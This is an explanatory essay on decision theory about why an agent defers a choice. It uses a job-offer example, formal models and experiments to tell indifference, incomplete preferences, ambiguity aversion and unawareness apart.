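# Why an agent declines to choose: telling unawareness from ambiguity aversion, incomplete preferences and indifference

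## Why might an agent decline to choose?

In decision theory, an agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) defers when it does not commit to an option now. It may postpone the decision, keep what it already has, ask for clarification or hand the choice to someone else. The textbook model of rational choice leaves little room for deferral, because it assumes that the agent can rank every option and so takes the best. Economists and philosophers have since developed models in which declining to choose makes sense for various reasons. The options may be nearly equal, the agent may be unable to compare them, it may dislike unknown odds, or it may suspect that it has overlooked something.

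Suppose Mara works at firm A, and firm B offers her a job. She asks B for a week to decide. She loses nothing by waiting, because B will hold the offer open and she will keep working at A in the meantime. She could have any of several reasons for asking.

Perhaps the two jobs are worth almost the same to her: equal pay, similar work, commutes that differ by five minutes.

Perhaps the agent is choosing between two very different jobs. Job A pays £50,000 but is in a small town that bores her, while job B pays £44,000 and is in a city where she would love to live. She cannot say how much city life is worth to her in pounds, and she does not feel that it exactly offsets the £6,000 difference in pay.

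Or she may not mind where she works but hesitate over B's pay, which is £45,000 plus a £10,000 bonus in any year when the firm hits its target. B is too new to have a record, so nobody can tell her how likely the bonus is.

Or she knows both jobs well and likes B better. But she has only worked in offices like these two, and she has an uneasy sense that there are kinds of work she has never thought of.

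B's recruiter gets the same message in every story, so the recruiter can't tell from the message which story is true. Economists call this a lack of identification, because a cause can be identified from data only if no other cause would produce the same data.

### Nearly equal, or not comparable

Decision theorists usually build their definitions from a single relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means that Mara finds A at least as good as B. Two more relations follow from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Strict preference, A ≻ B, means that A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not. Indifference, A ∼ B, means that both hold, so Mara ranks the jobs as exactly equal. Theorists normally also require the relation to be reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

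Completeness is the further requirement that, for every pair of options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both. An agent has incomplete preferences if neither holds for some pair. The options in that pair are incomparable, meaning that the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

Improving one of two options slightly helps show whether they are equal or incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. If the careers were equal in value, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Mara's choice between pay and the city is similar. One simple way to model it is to give her two scales, one for money and one for where she lives, and let her rank one job above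 another only when the scales don't rank them in opposite orders. If B offers an extra £200, the scales still rank the jobs in opposite orders, so she still ranks neither above the other.

The sweetening test adds a small bonus to one option to see whether it breaks a deadlock, but researchers dispute how much this can prove. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, the economist Truman Bewley (2002) wrote that if preference is nothing more than choice, incomparability is an empty category, because a person who picks one thing over another either will or will not take a small bribe to switch. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue instead that observed choices may be able to distinguish incomparability from indifference.

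Two jobs are unlikely to be exactly equal in value. They are more likely to be nearly tied, with a difference so small that noise or the effort of thinking can decide the choice. If job B is better for Mara by £20 a year, working that out isn't worth an evening of her time. With small goods, though, people do seem to have real ties. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 laboratory subjects pick as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift-card pairs. Of these subjects, 100 chose almost as a consistent utility maximiser would, and 83% of those 100 had at least one tie. The design assumes that preferences are complete, so a subject who picked two bundles because she could not rank them would also count as indifferent.

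A tie or near-tie removes Mara's reason to hurry but gives her no positive reason to wait. Since waiting a week has no downside, she may as well do so.

### Odds that nobody can state

Mara could choose without knowing whether B will pay the bonus if she could put a probability on it. At a 60% chance, B would be worth £51,000 to her on average, against £50,000 for A, and she would take B (treating pounds as utility to keep the sums easy). Her difficulty is ambiguity, because she knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

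*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the standard demonstration that people mind not knowing the probabilities. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) describes a version with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. The subject knows that one urn has 50 of each colour, but she knows nothing about the mix in the other. She bets on the colour of a ball drawn at random from one of the urns and wins $100 if she is right. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the urn with the known mix.

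No probability fits that pattern. Preferring the known urn for a bet on black implies that black has less than an even chance in the other urn, and preferring it for a bet on red implies the same about red. Both can't be true, because the two chances must add up to one. This preference for known odds over similar bets with unknown odds is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg thought it was deliberate and orderly. People act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, without really expecting the worst.

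To model it, theorists replace the single probability with a set of priors, the collection C of probability distributions that the agent takes seriously when it cannot settle on one. Suppose Mara takes seriously every chance of a bonus from 20% to 80%. B's expected pay then runs from £47,000 to £53,000, while A's stays at £50,000. What she does next depends on the rule she applies to the set. Writing E_p[u(A)] for the expected utility of A under the distribution p:

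- Unanimity rule: A ≽ B if and only if E_p[u(A)] ≥ E_p[u(B)] for every p in C.
- Worst-case rule: A ≽ B if and only if the lowest value of E_p[u(A)] over C is at least as high as the lowest value of E_p[u(B)] over C.

Under the worst-case rule, which theorists also call maxmin expected utility, B is worth £47,000 and Mara prefers A. The rule also reproduces the urn choices. If the chance of each colour ranges from 20% to 80%, a bet on the unknown urn is worth $20 and a bet on the known one $50. Under this rule, Mara's preferences are complete, so she is not undecided. If she asks for a week, she either hopes to learn the odds or has already chosen A and is delaying out of politeness.

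The unanimity rule is Bewley's, though he uses the strict version, with "higher" in place of "at least as high". Under it she has no ranking of A and B, because A is better if the chance of a bonus is below one half, B is better if it is above, and her set contains distributions of both kinds. Her preferences would be complete only if the set shrank to a single distribution. Bewley therefore adds an assumption of inertia, meaning that the agent stays with the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. He claims only that inertia is consistent with reason, not that reason requires it.

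So incomplete preferences can come from beliefs as well as from tastes. If Mara has no fixed odds for the bonus, she may still know exactly what £50,000 or £55,000 is worth to her. But if her difficulty is weighing pay against the city, she would be stuck even if she knew everything about both jobs.

The two rules can also describe one person. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) give an agent two preference relations based on the same set of priors. The unanimity rule identifies the choices she could convince others are right. The worst-case rule identifies the choices others could not convince her are wrong, and it covers every pair of options because she eventually has to choose. An axiom called Caution links the two rules by requiring her to treat a certain option as at least as good as an uncertain one unless there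 is a compelling case for the uncertain one. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this is a demanding assumption. If it holds, Mara may have no ranking she could defend on Monday and still firmly choose A on Friday without learning anything new.

### Something missing from the list

All of this assumes that Mara is aware of the whole problem. *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (Piermont, 2017) drops that assumption. In its example, Hal will buy a phone in six months. Three models will be on sale, but he has never heard of one of them, so he cannot prefer it, reject it or give it a probability.

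Let X be the set of options that exist and W the subset the agent can conceive of. The agent is unaware if X contains an option outside W. Its unawareness is naive if it does not suspect this, and introspective if it considers it possible that something lies outside W. Piermont needs a logic with quantifiers to express introspective unawareness, because the agent must be able to think "there exists something I have not thought of" without being able to think of the thing itself.

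Unawareness can make an agent wait only if it is introspective, meaning that the agent suspects it is missing something. If Hal is naive, he sees two phones and expects to see the same two in six months. A naive Mara sees two jobs, prefers B and accepts it. Her choice may be a poor one, but her unawareness doesn't delay it. The suspicion alone is enough to make an agent wait, even when it is mistaken. In one of Piermont's examples, an agent has thought of every available option but doesn't know that it has, and is unwilling to commit.

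If Hal were unsure only about next spring's prices, he could leave his mother a contingent plan, a binding instruction that fixes in advance what she will buy in each circumstance, and lose nothing by it. Such a plan does not solve the suspicious Hal's problem, because he cannot write an instruction that mentions a phone he has never heard of.

An agent may be unaware of an event rather than an option. Suppose it has never occurred to Mara that B's owner might sell the firm and move it abroad. Her list of jobs is then complete, but she has the value of one of them wrong. Quiggin (2023), in *Seven types of ambiguity*, recalls that even people who took the prospect of a pandemic seriously mostly did not think of lockdowns and border closures until these were imminent. Quiggin uses a bet to argue that overlooking an event is different from giving it zero probability. Someone who thinks an event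 is impossible will gladly bet against it, as long as she trusts the other side to pay. But offering the same bet to someone who has never thought of the event brings it to mind, and she will then usually consider it possible. This makes unawareness hard to measure, because any question that names the missing event or option also makes the person aware of it.

On Quiggin's view, all ambiguity comes from limited awareness, so there is no clean line between unknown odds and unawareness. An agent that has thought of a proposition p ("B hits its target") but not of a related q ("B's parent company can change the target") cannot give p one probability, because p covers two situations that the agent does not distinguish. As the agent's awareness grows, its set of priors shrinks, eventually to a single distribution. Most of the models above assume instead that an agent can list everything that might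 happen and still be unable to assign odds to it. Ellsberg's urn certainly seems to fit that assumption, since everyone in the experiment knows what the possible colours are.

### Waiting, staying put and asking

*Confidence as a Source of Deferral* (Hill, 2015) describes deferring as leaving a decision open for someone else, one's later self or nature to take. Mara leaves the decision to herself next week and, until then, keeps the default, her job at A. If B's offer lapsed tonight, however, going to bed without answering would keep the default without postponing the decision. Keeping a default because one thinks it best, as Mara does under the worst-case rule, also differs from status-quo bias, which means choosing an option more often because it is the default.

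Asking for clarification can reveal more than a delay does. "How many firms like yours hit their targets?" suggests that the agent doesn't know the odds. "Do you have other kinds of role?" suggests that the agent suspects the list of options is incomplete. "What counts as the target?" is about wording that has two readings, which is what "ambiguous" means outside decision theory. No question to B will help Mara compare a salary with a city. Many requests, such as "Could you tell me a bit more?", are too vague to sort in this way.

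Hill divides the reasons for deferring into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic reasons concern something beyond the present decision, such as what the agent will know later, while intrinsic reasons concern only how sure the agent is about the options it has now. In these terms, Mara's suspicion about jobs she hasn't imagined is an extrinsic reason, and her inability to rank pay against the city is an intrinsic one.

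Economists had mostly studied extrinsic reasons for costly deferral. In Hill's model, the agent may instead pay to defer because it is unsure. The agent has a nested family of sets of priors and requires unanimity across a larger set when the decision is more important. If the priors in that set do not agree on an option, the agent defers when deferring costs less than the discomfort of deciding while unsure. Otherwise it goes by its single best guess. Hill suggests that this might explain why people pay fund managers whose better information does not seem to justify the fee.

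### What would settle it

How B's recruiter can get an answer from Mara depends on why she is declining to choose. If the two jobs are nearly tied for her, a £200 signing bonus is enough. A coin toss would also work, since an indifferent person, as Gerasimou notes, does not care whether chance or somebody else makes the choice. If she is torn because she wants both the city and the money, neither the bonus nor the coin toss will bring her any relief. On the two-scale model, B has to match A's pay, which takes another £6,000.

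If Mara is worried about the bonus, the easiest remedy is information. If she learns that comparable firms hit their targets in seven years out of ten, B is worth £52,000 and she accepts. Tossing a coin between the jobs does not help her under the worst-case rule, because the toss has a lowest expected value of £48,500 and she can have £50,000 by staying where she is. A coin can help with unknown odds in other cases. Someone who tosses one to pick a colour in Ellsberg's unknown urn has a chance of exactly one half of winning, whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. A willingness to choose at random does not prove indifference, however. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) treats random choice as something that may also come from being unable to decide.

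If Mara suspects a gap, she needs a longer list or time to look for one. But offering a longer list can backfire. In another of Piermont's examples, Hal's mother wants to hire him to write a program. Hal knows two programming languages but has never heard of a third, which in some circumstances would be better for both him and his mother. If she mentions it, he will wonder what else he has missed and what he could do on his own that summer, and he will ask for more than the better language is worth to her. So she doesn't mention it, and he signs.

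## Why does a refusal to choose not reveal its own cause?

B's recruiter has only one message from Mara. Even if the recruiter knew, for every pair of jobs Mara has heard of, whether she finds the first at least as good as the second, the recruiter still couldn't tell whether she is missing an option. No set of choices between pairs, made once and at one moment, could reveal more than that information.

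### The same ranking with and without a missing option

Piermont proves this in a short remark. Take any list of options W, finite or countably infinite, and any relation ≽ on it. Then the following statements are equivalent:

1. ≽ is reflexive and transitive.
2. ≽ is the known ranking of some agent who is aware of every option there is, though she may be unsure how good they are.
3. ≽ is the known ranking of some agent who is aware of everything in W but unaware of at least one further option.

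In the model, a state of the world is a full description of how things might be, and in each state the agent has a true and complete ranking of the options. She may not know which state she is in. She knows that x is at least as good as y only if this holds in every state she considers possible, and she can act only on what she knows about options she has heard of.

The proof constructs both agents from the same relation, ≽. By a theorem of Evren and Ok, if ≽ is reflexive and transitive, there is a set U of utility functions such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U. If the functions disagree about a pair, ≽ leaves it unranked. Piermont treats each function in U as a state of the world and supposes that the agent cannot tell which state holds. She then knows that x is at least as good as y for her exactly when x ≽ y. This is the fully aware agent. To construct the unaware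 agent, he adds an object z that is not in W and supposes that she has not heard of it in any state. Her ranking of W does not change, and removing z gives the fully aware agent again.

His example has two states and three options, x, y and z, with utilities (1, 0, 2) in the first state and (0, 1, 2) in the second. The agent cannot tell the states apart. If she has heard of all three options, she ranks z first but cannot rank x against y. If she has heard only of x and y, she knows only that each is as good as itself, so she hesitates between them. An agent in a world where z does not exist, with utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1), hesitates in the same way. Although z would beat x and y in both states, the hesitation between x and y does not show whether the agent is unaware of z or z does not exist.

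The set U can also be read without any uncertainty. Let x be job B and y job A, and let the first function measure city life and the second measure pay. The utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) then describe a Mara who knows everything about both jobs but cannot weigh city life against pay. So the same relation fits someone who is torn between the two, someone who doesn't yet know which job she would enjoy more, and someone who has never heard of a third job she would love. A complete ranking is also reflexive and transitive, so an agent who never hesitates may also be unaware of something.

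Near-ties can also produce such a relation. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) models agents who can tell two options apart only if they are at least a certain number of places apart in an underlying order. If that number is two and the order is a, b, c, the agent ranks a above c but cannot tell b apart from either. An observer who records the close pairs as unranked gets a reflexive and transitive relation, and Piermont's construction applies to it.

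The remark assumes that the observer has not decided in advance what the options are. A recruiter who knew of the third job might notice that Mara never mentions it. But Mara might have heard of the job and dismissed it, and the recruiter could hardly check without bringing it up.

### Unimagined details and unknown odds

Unawareness of events overlaps with ambiguity aversion. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty, due to Leonard Savage, assumes that the agent can describe each state finely enough to fix the result of every action. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, study an agent whose descriptions are too coarse for this. She knows that they leave out details that affect the outcome, but she can't say what those details are.

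Suppose that when Mara thinks about B's bonus, she can put odds on the state of B's market next year, but in a middling market B might or might not hit its target.

| B's market next year | Mara's probability | Pay at B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | £45,000 |
| Middling | 60% | £45,000 or £55,000, depending on details she cannot think of |
| Strong | 20% | £55,000 |

If she guards against those details, she uses the lower figure, £45,000, for a middling market. B is then worth 0.2 × £45,000 + 0.6 × £45,000 + 0.2 × £55,000 = £47,000, so she stays at A, which pays £50,000. The Mara who applied the worst-case rule to every chance of a bonus from 20% to 80% also valued B at £47,000.

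The two Maras also put the same value on every other bet about the bonus. Suppose a bet pays *a* if B pays the bonus and *b* if it doesn't. The Mara who guards against missing details values it at 0.2*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.6 min(*a*, *b*). The Mara who lacks odds values it at the minimum of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* for *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. Both values equal 0.2*a* + 0.8*b* when *a* is larger and 0.8*a* + 0.2*b* when *b* is larger.

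A middling market has a 60% chance, but Mara doesn't know how much of that belongs to "bonus" and how much to "no bonus". Each possible split gives one probability distribution, and together the splits give every chance of a bonus from 20% to 80%. Assuming the worst about the missing details therefore amounts to picking the worst split.

The general version has the same form. Let ω stand for a coarse event with probability p(ω), and let Γ(ω) be the set of fully described states that it leaves open. The cautious agent values an action f at

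V(f) = Σ p(ω) × min{u(f(s)) : s in Γ(ω)}, summing over all the coarse events ω.

Let ν(E) be the total probability of the coarse events that guarantee E. For Mara, ν(bonus) and ν(no bonus) are both 0.2, though one or the other is certain to happen. These weights are non-additive because they sum to less than one, as the bets on Ellsberg's unknown urn seem to require. V(f) is the average utility of f under ν, calculated with the Choquet integral, a method of averaging that works with non-additive weights. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992), in *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral*, prove that for weights of this kind the integral is an average of minima. Economists already used Choquet averages to model ambiguity aversion.

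Mukerji (1996), in *Understanding the nonadditive probability decision model*, derives non-additive beliefs by assuming an agent who knows that she has not anticipated everything. If she is also cautious in a certain way, she may choose by Choquet averages. Ghirardato (1995), in *Coping With Ignorance*, derives a similar rule from axioms about an agent who knows that her list of states is too coarse. He notes that some existing decision rules are special cases of his, but with a different interpretation. An observer who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell which interpretation is correct.

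Both of these models take the agent's coarse events as given, although an observer could not see them. Epstein and colleagues instead derive them from choices between menus, which are sets of options from which the agent will choose later. The overlap with ambiguity aversion remains, because in one of their two models the agent expects to learn the missing details before she chooses from the menu, and her choices follow the worst-case rule, applied to the probabilities of her own future tastes.

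In *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (1998), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini hoped for a counterpart to Ellsberg's urn, a thought experiment in which someone who knows she has overlooked things behaves sensibly but in a way the standard theory can't account for. They also wondered whether anyone could formally distinguish such a person from one who dislikes unknown odds. Epstein and colleagues find a behaviour that violates the standard theory. To the cautious Mara, a bet that pays £10,000 if B pays the bonus is worth £2,000, and so is a bet that pays £10,000 if B doesn't. If a fair coin picks her bet after the missing details have settled, she can expect £5,000 however they settle. If the coin is tossed first, she holds one of the two bets, which is worth £2,000 to her. She therefore has a reason to prefer the later toss. But the Mara who lacks odds has the same reason,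 with the same amounts, so this preference doesn't distinguish them.

A model less cautious than these still overlaps with a theory of ambiguity, though a different one. Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, object to the extreme caution because a policy maker who thinks that cutting emissions by 50% or by 30% could each have almost any payoff would have to call the two policies equally good. Their own model lets the agent hold beliefs about payoffs inside a coarse event. In their example, an oil trader can think only of peace or war in the Middle East, and each leaves a wide range of oil prices open. She would rather bet on 13 of the 37 numbers on a roulette wheel than on her oil contract paying out more than $1.1 million. She would also rather bet against those 13 numbers than against that payout. The first preference implies that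 the chance of the payout is below 13/37, and the second that the chance of not getting it is below 24/37, so the two chances add up to less than one, which is Ellsberg's pattern again. Their formula closely resembles one that Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji had devised for ambiguity.

These agents' rules rank every pair of bets, so none of them is undecided. But coarse beliefs can also leave an agent undecided. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) reviews rules for choosing with weights like ν, and some of them leave actions incomparable when there is too little information. If Mara applied the unanimity rule to the possible splits, she would again rank neither job above the other, and she might well ask for a week to decide.

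### What would give the observer more to go on

Kochov (2009), in *A Model of Limited Foresight*, explains why single-period choices are not enough to tell whether someone understands an event. To test this without also testing what odds she gives the event, an observer needs a payment that depends on the event but has the same total whatever happens. In a single period, a payment with the same total whatever happens is just a fixed sum, and how she values a fixed sum reveals nothing about how she sees events. With several payment dates, gains on one date can cancel losses on another, and Kochov builds a test on this. Piermont also uses time, asking whether the agent would pay to postpone a choice even when she could specify any contingent plan in advance.

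An agent's ranking of menus can show that she wants to keep her options open without revealing which future tastes she foresees. In a model by David Kreps, which Dekel and colleagues discuss, the agent values a menu by adding up, over all the tastes she might turn out to have, the utility of the best item on it. Suppose there are three items and she cares only about how many of them a menu contains. She might foresee three possible tastes, each of which values a different item at 1 and the others at 0. Menus of one, two and three items are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Or the three tastes might each value one item at 2, another at 1 and the last at 0, with each item taking each value once. The menus are then worth 3, 5 and 6. Both versions rank the menus identically, so an observer cannot tell from the ranking which tastes she foresees. Adding lotteries to the menus can identify the set of possible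 tastes, but Epstein and colleagues have shown that the overlap with ambiguity aversion remains.

The extra choices must also include one that the suspected cause could affect. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), someone who designs a contract may suspect that she has overlooked a type of cost. She cannot act on that suspicion in the model, for example by consulting an expert, so it never affects what she does. Similarly, Mara's unease about jobs she has never thought of might not show if she had to name A or B tonight, but it could show if she were able to pay for a week's search. A small bonus or a charge for waiting may also reveal differences that a free week hides.

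Watching an agent make the same choice repeatedly may reveal nothing new. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, compare two agents with mistaken ideas of cause and effect. A colonial governor pays a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding the snakes. The cobras multiply, so he learns that he was wrong. A tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they never have cause to reconsider, and an observer could watch them for centuries without seeing a change.

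The alternative is to use evidence other than choice, such as how long Mara takes, the reasons she gives or, if the agent is a computer program, its internal workings. The easiest option for the recruiter would be to ask her.

### Asking changes what the agent knows

The problem, as with Quiggin's bet, is that a question can make the agent aware of something they had overlooked. Piermont adds that even a question that names nothing specific can change what the agent has in mind. Asking "Could there be options you haven't thought of?" may lead someone to suspect for the first time that there are.

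Dekel and colleagues describe a case in which merely mentioning an event could change a decision. A man can spend his money on an umbrella, save it or invest it in Haiti. The umbrella is worth 5 to him if it rains and 6 if it doesn't, saving is worth 0 if it rains and 8 if it doesn't, and the investment is worth 10 unless there is a revolution, when it is worth −100. If revolution has never crossed his mind, and he implicitly assumes that there won't be one, he invests. If somebody then remarks that a revolution might or might not happen, a cautious man will not invest, even though the remark gives no odds. The same remark would not change the decision of a man who had already ruled out a revolution.

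His change of mind is therefore some evidence that he had overlooked the event. But this test works only once for each event, and only if the tester already knows what the man has missed. He may also wonder why anyone would mention revolutions without a reason, in which case the remark has given him information about the odds after all.

Piermont avoids such prompts by having the observer ask the agent to write down the options she considers relevant and how she rates them. The observer then studies only her preferences over what she has written. Nobody mentions anything she could not have thought of herself, and the method works even if the observer is also unaware of the missing option.

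## How can indifference be told from an inability to compare?

Suppose Mara has looked at every job she might want and knows what each involves, but she still hasn't answered B. The recruiter now suspects that she either likes the two jobs equally or cannot compare them. To find out which, the recruiter raises B's offer by £50 a year.

### What a small bonus can show

If the jobs are tied for Mara, the £50 should decide her choice. B+ is job B with the £50 added. She prefers B+ to B because it is the same job with more money, and B is at least as good for her as A, so by transitivity B+ is at least as good as A. If A were also at least as good as B+, then B, which is as good as A, would be at least as good as B+ too. But she prefers B+ to B, so A is not at least as good as B+. She therefore strictly prefers B+ to A and should accept it.

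The sweetening test uses the same reasoning in reverse. If Mara preferred neither job before the raise and still doesn't prefer B+ to A, the jobs were not tied, so she must be unable to rank them.

This can happen when £50 is small compared with her doubts about how to weigh the two jobs. Say she thinks living in the city is worth at least £4,000 a year to her and at most £9,000, and can't narrow it down. B is in the city and pays £6,000 less than A. At the low figure A is better by £2,000, and at the high figure B is better by £3,000. Raising B's pay by £50 changes these amounts to £1,950 and £3,050, so she still can't rank the two jobs.

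Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and they usually apply it to which option is better rather than to which one people choose. Raz's lawyer and clarinettist are one example. In another, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, a drinker finds that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of jasmine tea tastes better than the other. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but it need not taste better than the coffee. Raz takes such cases to show that the options are incomparable. Chang concludes only that none of "better", "worse" and "equally good" applies, and argues that the drinks are comparable by a fourth relation, parity. On either view, the pair is unranked in decision theory.

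One reply, defended by the philosopher John Broome, is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. If it is indeterminate whether the coffee is better, nobody is entitled to the premise that it isn't. Another reply is that the drinker is uncertain. One of the drinks may be better without the drinker being able to tell, and not judging it better is different from judging that it is not. Mara's behaviour can't show whether her ranking has a gap or a vague boundary, because she would hesitate in the same way in either case. Uncertainty is easier to test for. If she doesn't know which job she would enjoy more, a month's trial of each should help, and if she is still stuck afterwards, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation.

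The argument also depends on conditions such as the transitivity used above. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) derive the exact conditions under which it reveals incompleteness, and show that it is one of three arguments that would give the same conclusion. They doubt that this conclusion threatens rational choice, since the cases are arguably a problem only for someone whose ranking is complete. If Mara's ranking is incomplete, she can be stuck between A and B, and also between A and B+, without contradicting herself, but a complete ranking with this pattern would violate transitivity.

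### Differences too small to notice

Most people cannot taste the difference between coffee with no sugar and coffee with one grain, or between one grain and two, but they can taste the difference between none and several hundred. If each cup in a series has one more grain than the cup before it, they are indifferent between neighboring cups but not between the first and the last, so this kind of indifference is not transitive. Duncan Luce introduced a model of it in 1956.

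That is a serious problem for the sweetening test. Suppose Mara notices a difference between two unlike jobs only if it is worth more than £300 a year to her. A and B are worth the same, and she doesn't notice that B+ is worth £50 more than A. She would still take B+ over B, because it is plainly the same job with more pay. Her choices therefore meet the test for incomparability, although the jobs are tied. The same happens with a near-tie. If B is better by £20 and A's manager offers her another £50 to stay, A becomes better by £30, and she notices neither difference.

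The recruiter can learn more by varying the bonus. The Mara who misses differences of up to £300 will accept B once the bonus exceeds £300. The Mara who values city life at £4,000 to £9,000 will not accept B until the bonus exceeds £2,000, and will not choose A until A's pay rises by more than £3,000. *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice* (Feldman and Zhou, 2022) reports an experiment based on this principle. Subjects work through lists of choices between lotteries and may defer some of them, which gives the range over which each subject is unsure.

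Another method is to ask people where they become unsure. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a design by Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer in which each row of a list offers a choice between the same lottery and a sure amount of money, which rises slightly from row to row. In each row, subjects report whether they are sure they prefer the lottery, sure they prefer the money, or unsure. They then name the row within the unsure range where they would switch if they had to. Only the switching row affects what they are paid, so they lose no money by reporting a range that is too wide or too narrow.

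Even an accurate range can have two explanations. Suppose Mara values city life at exactly £6,500, which makes B better by £500, but notices a difference between unlike jobs only when it exceeds £2,500. She would accept B when its raise exceeds £2,000 and A when its raise exceeds £3,000, just as she would if she could not put a single figure on city life. To tell the two explanations apart, the recruiter would have to see how she chooses between other jobs. If she readily notices a £300 difference in pay between two offices in the same city, she is not generally bad at noticing small differences in money. Her threshold might still rise as the jobs become less alike, but such a threshold is hard to tell apart from an inability to compare.

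### Can one option stand in for the other?

Eliaz and Ok proposed a criterion that uses larger menus. They assume that the agent is willing to choose any option unless the menu contains something it strictly prefers. If the agent is indifferent between two options, they are interchangeable, and it accepts both or rejects both whenever they appear together. If it cannot compare them, there should be a menu containing both where it accepts the first and rejects the second, and another menu containing both where it accepts the second.

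Adding the improved job B+ creates such a menu. If Mara can't compare A and B, she would accept either when offered only those two. Once B+ is available, she would reject B, because B+ is the same job with more money, but she would still accept A. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B+ to both.

The table adds a different rule, under which she chooses only if some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers.

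| Menu | A and B tied | Cannot compare A with B or B+; accepts anything unbeaten | Cannot compare A with B or B+; accepts only a clear best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A or B | A or B | Defers |
| B, B+ | B+ | B+ | B+ |
| A, B, B+ | B+ | A or B+ | Defers |

The criterion works only if, for every pair the agent cannot compare, there is a third option like B+ that is better or worse than one of the pair but unranked against the other. Eliaz and Ok call preferences with this property regular. Gerasimou counted how many incomplete rankings that also contain ties are regular. With three options, none are. With four, 54 of the 85 possible rankings are, and with six, about 80% are.

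Another weakness is that an agent that accepts any unbeaten option considers only which options beat which. If every tie in its ranking were replaced by an inability to compare, it would make the same choices. So if Mara ever accepts only one of A and B from a menu containing both, they are not tied, but if she never does, she may still be unable to compare them.

Gerasimou shows that the second rule, choosing only a clear best option, does not have this weakness. Under that rule, two options are tied if the agent always accepts or rejects them together, and incomparable if it never chooses either when both are present. If tied options became incomparable, the agent would start to defer, and the observer would see the difference. But this works only if the agent defers whenever it lacks a clear best option, which the observer has to assume.

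### Paying to postpone

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004), like Bewley, see a difficulty in relying on choices alone. In *Are preferences incomplete?*, they argue that choices cannot directly reveal incomplete preferences, because being unable to compare is a fact about what goes on in someone's mind. They therefore let people postpone the choice and paid them a little if they chose immediately.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, asked subjects to choose between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. In a made-up example, a subject might choose between £9 for certain and an even chance of £5 or £15. She could commit to one option now and get a small bonus on top of whatever she received, or choose a week later without the bonus. If she were indifferent, she would commit and collect the bonus. If she gave up the bonus to wait, Danan and Ziegelmeyer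 counted her as unable to compare the two options.

They found that preferences were significantly incomplete, but that allowing for this left their estimates of subjects' risk aversion broadly unchanged. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* (Danan, 2005) reports that measured indecisiveness is significantly above zero and stable across lotteries of different riskiness.

The results depend on Danan's stated assumption that a person is indecisive between two options if and only if she strictly prefers postponing the choice to committing to either. But someone can have a complete ranking today and expect it to change. On Monday, a student who prefers the lottery may know that by the following Monday she could be short of rent and want the sure money. She would pay to wait, so the experiment would count her as indecisive.

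Costa-Gomes and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping everything within one session. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, students saw menus drawn from five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One was wireless but from a less familiar brand. Half of the design used the usual forced choice, and the other half let subjects select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer drew one menu for each subject, who made a final choice from it. One subject in four won the headset she had chosen. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 of a £7 endowment in the first experiment and 50p of £8 in the second. Winners who had chosen a headset and then changed their minds lost £4 or £6.

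An indifferent subject has no reason to defer here, because she loses nothing by picking either headset and keeping it. Even if one headset is worth 30p more to her, she loses at most 30p by picking the wrong one, which is less than the charge for deferring. Yet about a third of the subjects deferred at least once, and these subjects deferred at nearly half of the menus.

However, the expected cost of each deferral was less than a penny, because the charge applied only to winners and only at the menu that the computer drew. A subject with complete preferences that take effort to work out might have thought this worth paying. By deferring at every hard menu, she could save her thinking for the one menu that counted.

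In the first experiment, subjects could also try the headsets on before the final choice, so they might have deferred to get information. In the second, they learned nothing new but deferred about as often. This suggests that they did not defer mainly to get information, though deferring also cost less in the second experiment, which may have made up for the lack of a trial.

The choices subjects make when they don't defer give some support to incomplete preferences. If subjects defer only when they cannot compare the options, their remaining choices should be consistent. Pooling both experiments, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 71% of the subjects who could defer made choices free of reversals and cycles, against 57% of those who had to choose. But subjects who make fewer choices have fewer chances to be inconsistent. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the share of simulated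 random choosers who would have been consistent on the same menus, which reduced the gap from 14 percentage points to about four. In a further experiment with money lotteries at the University of Alicante, being able to defer made no significant overall difference to consistency.

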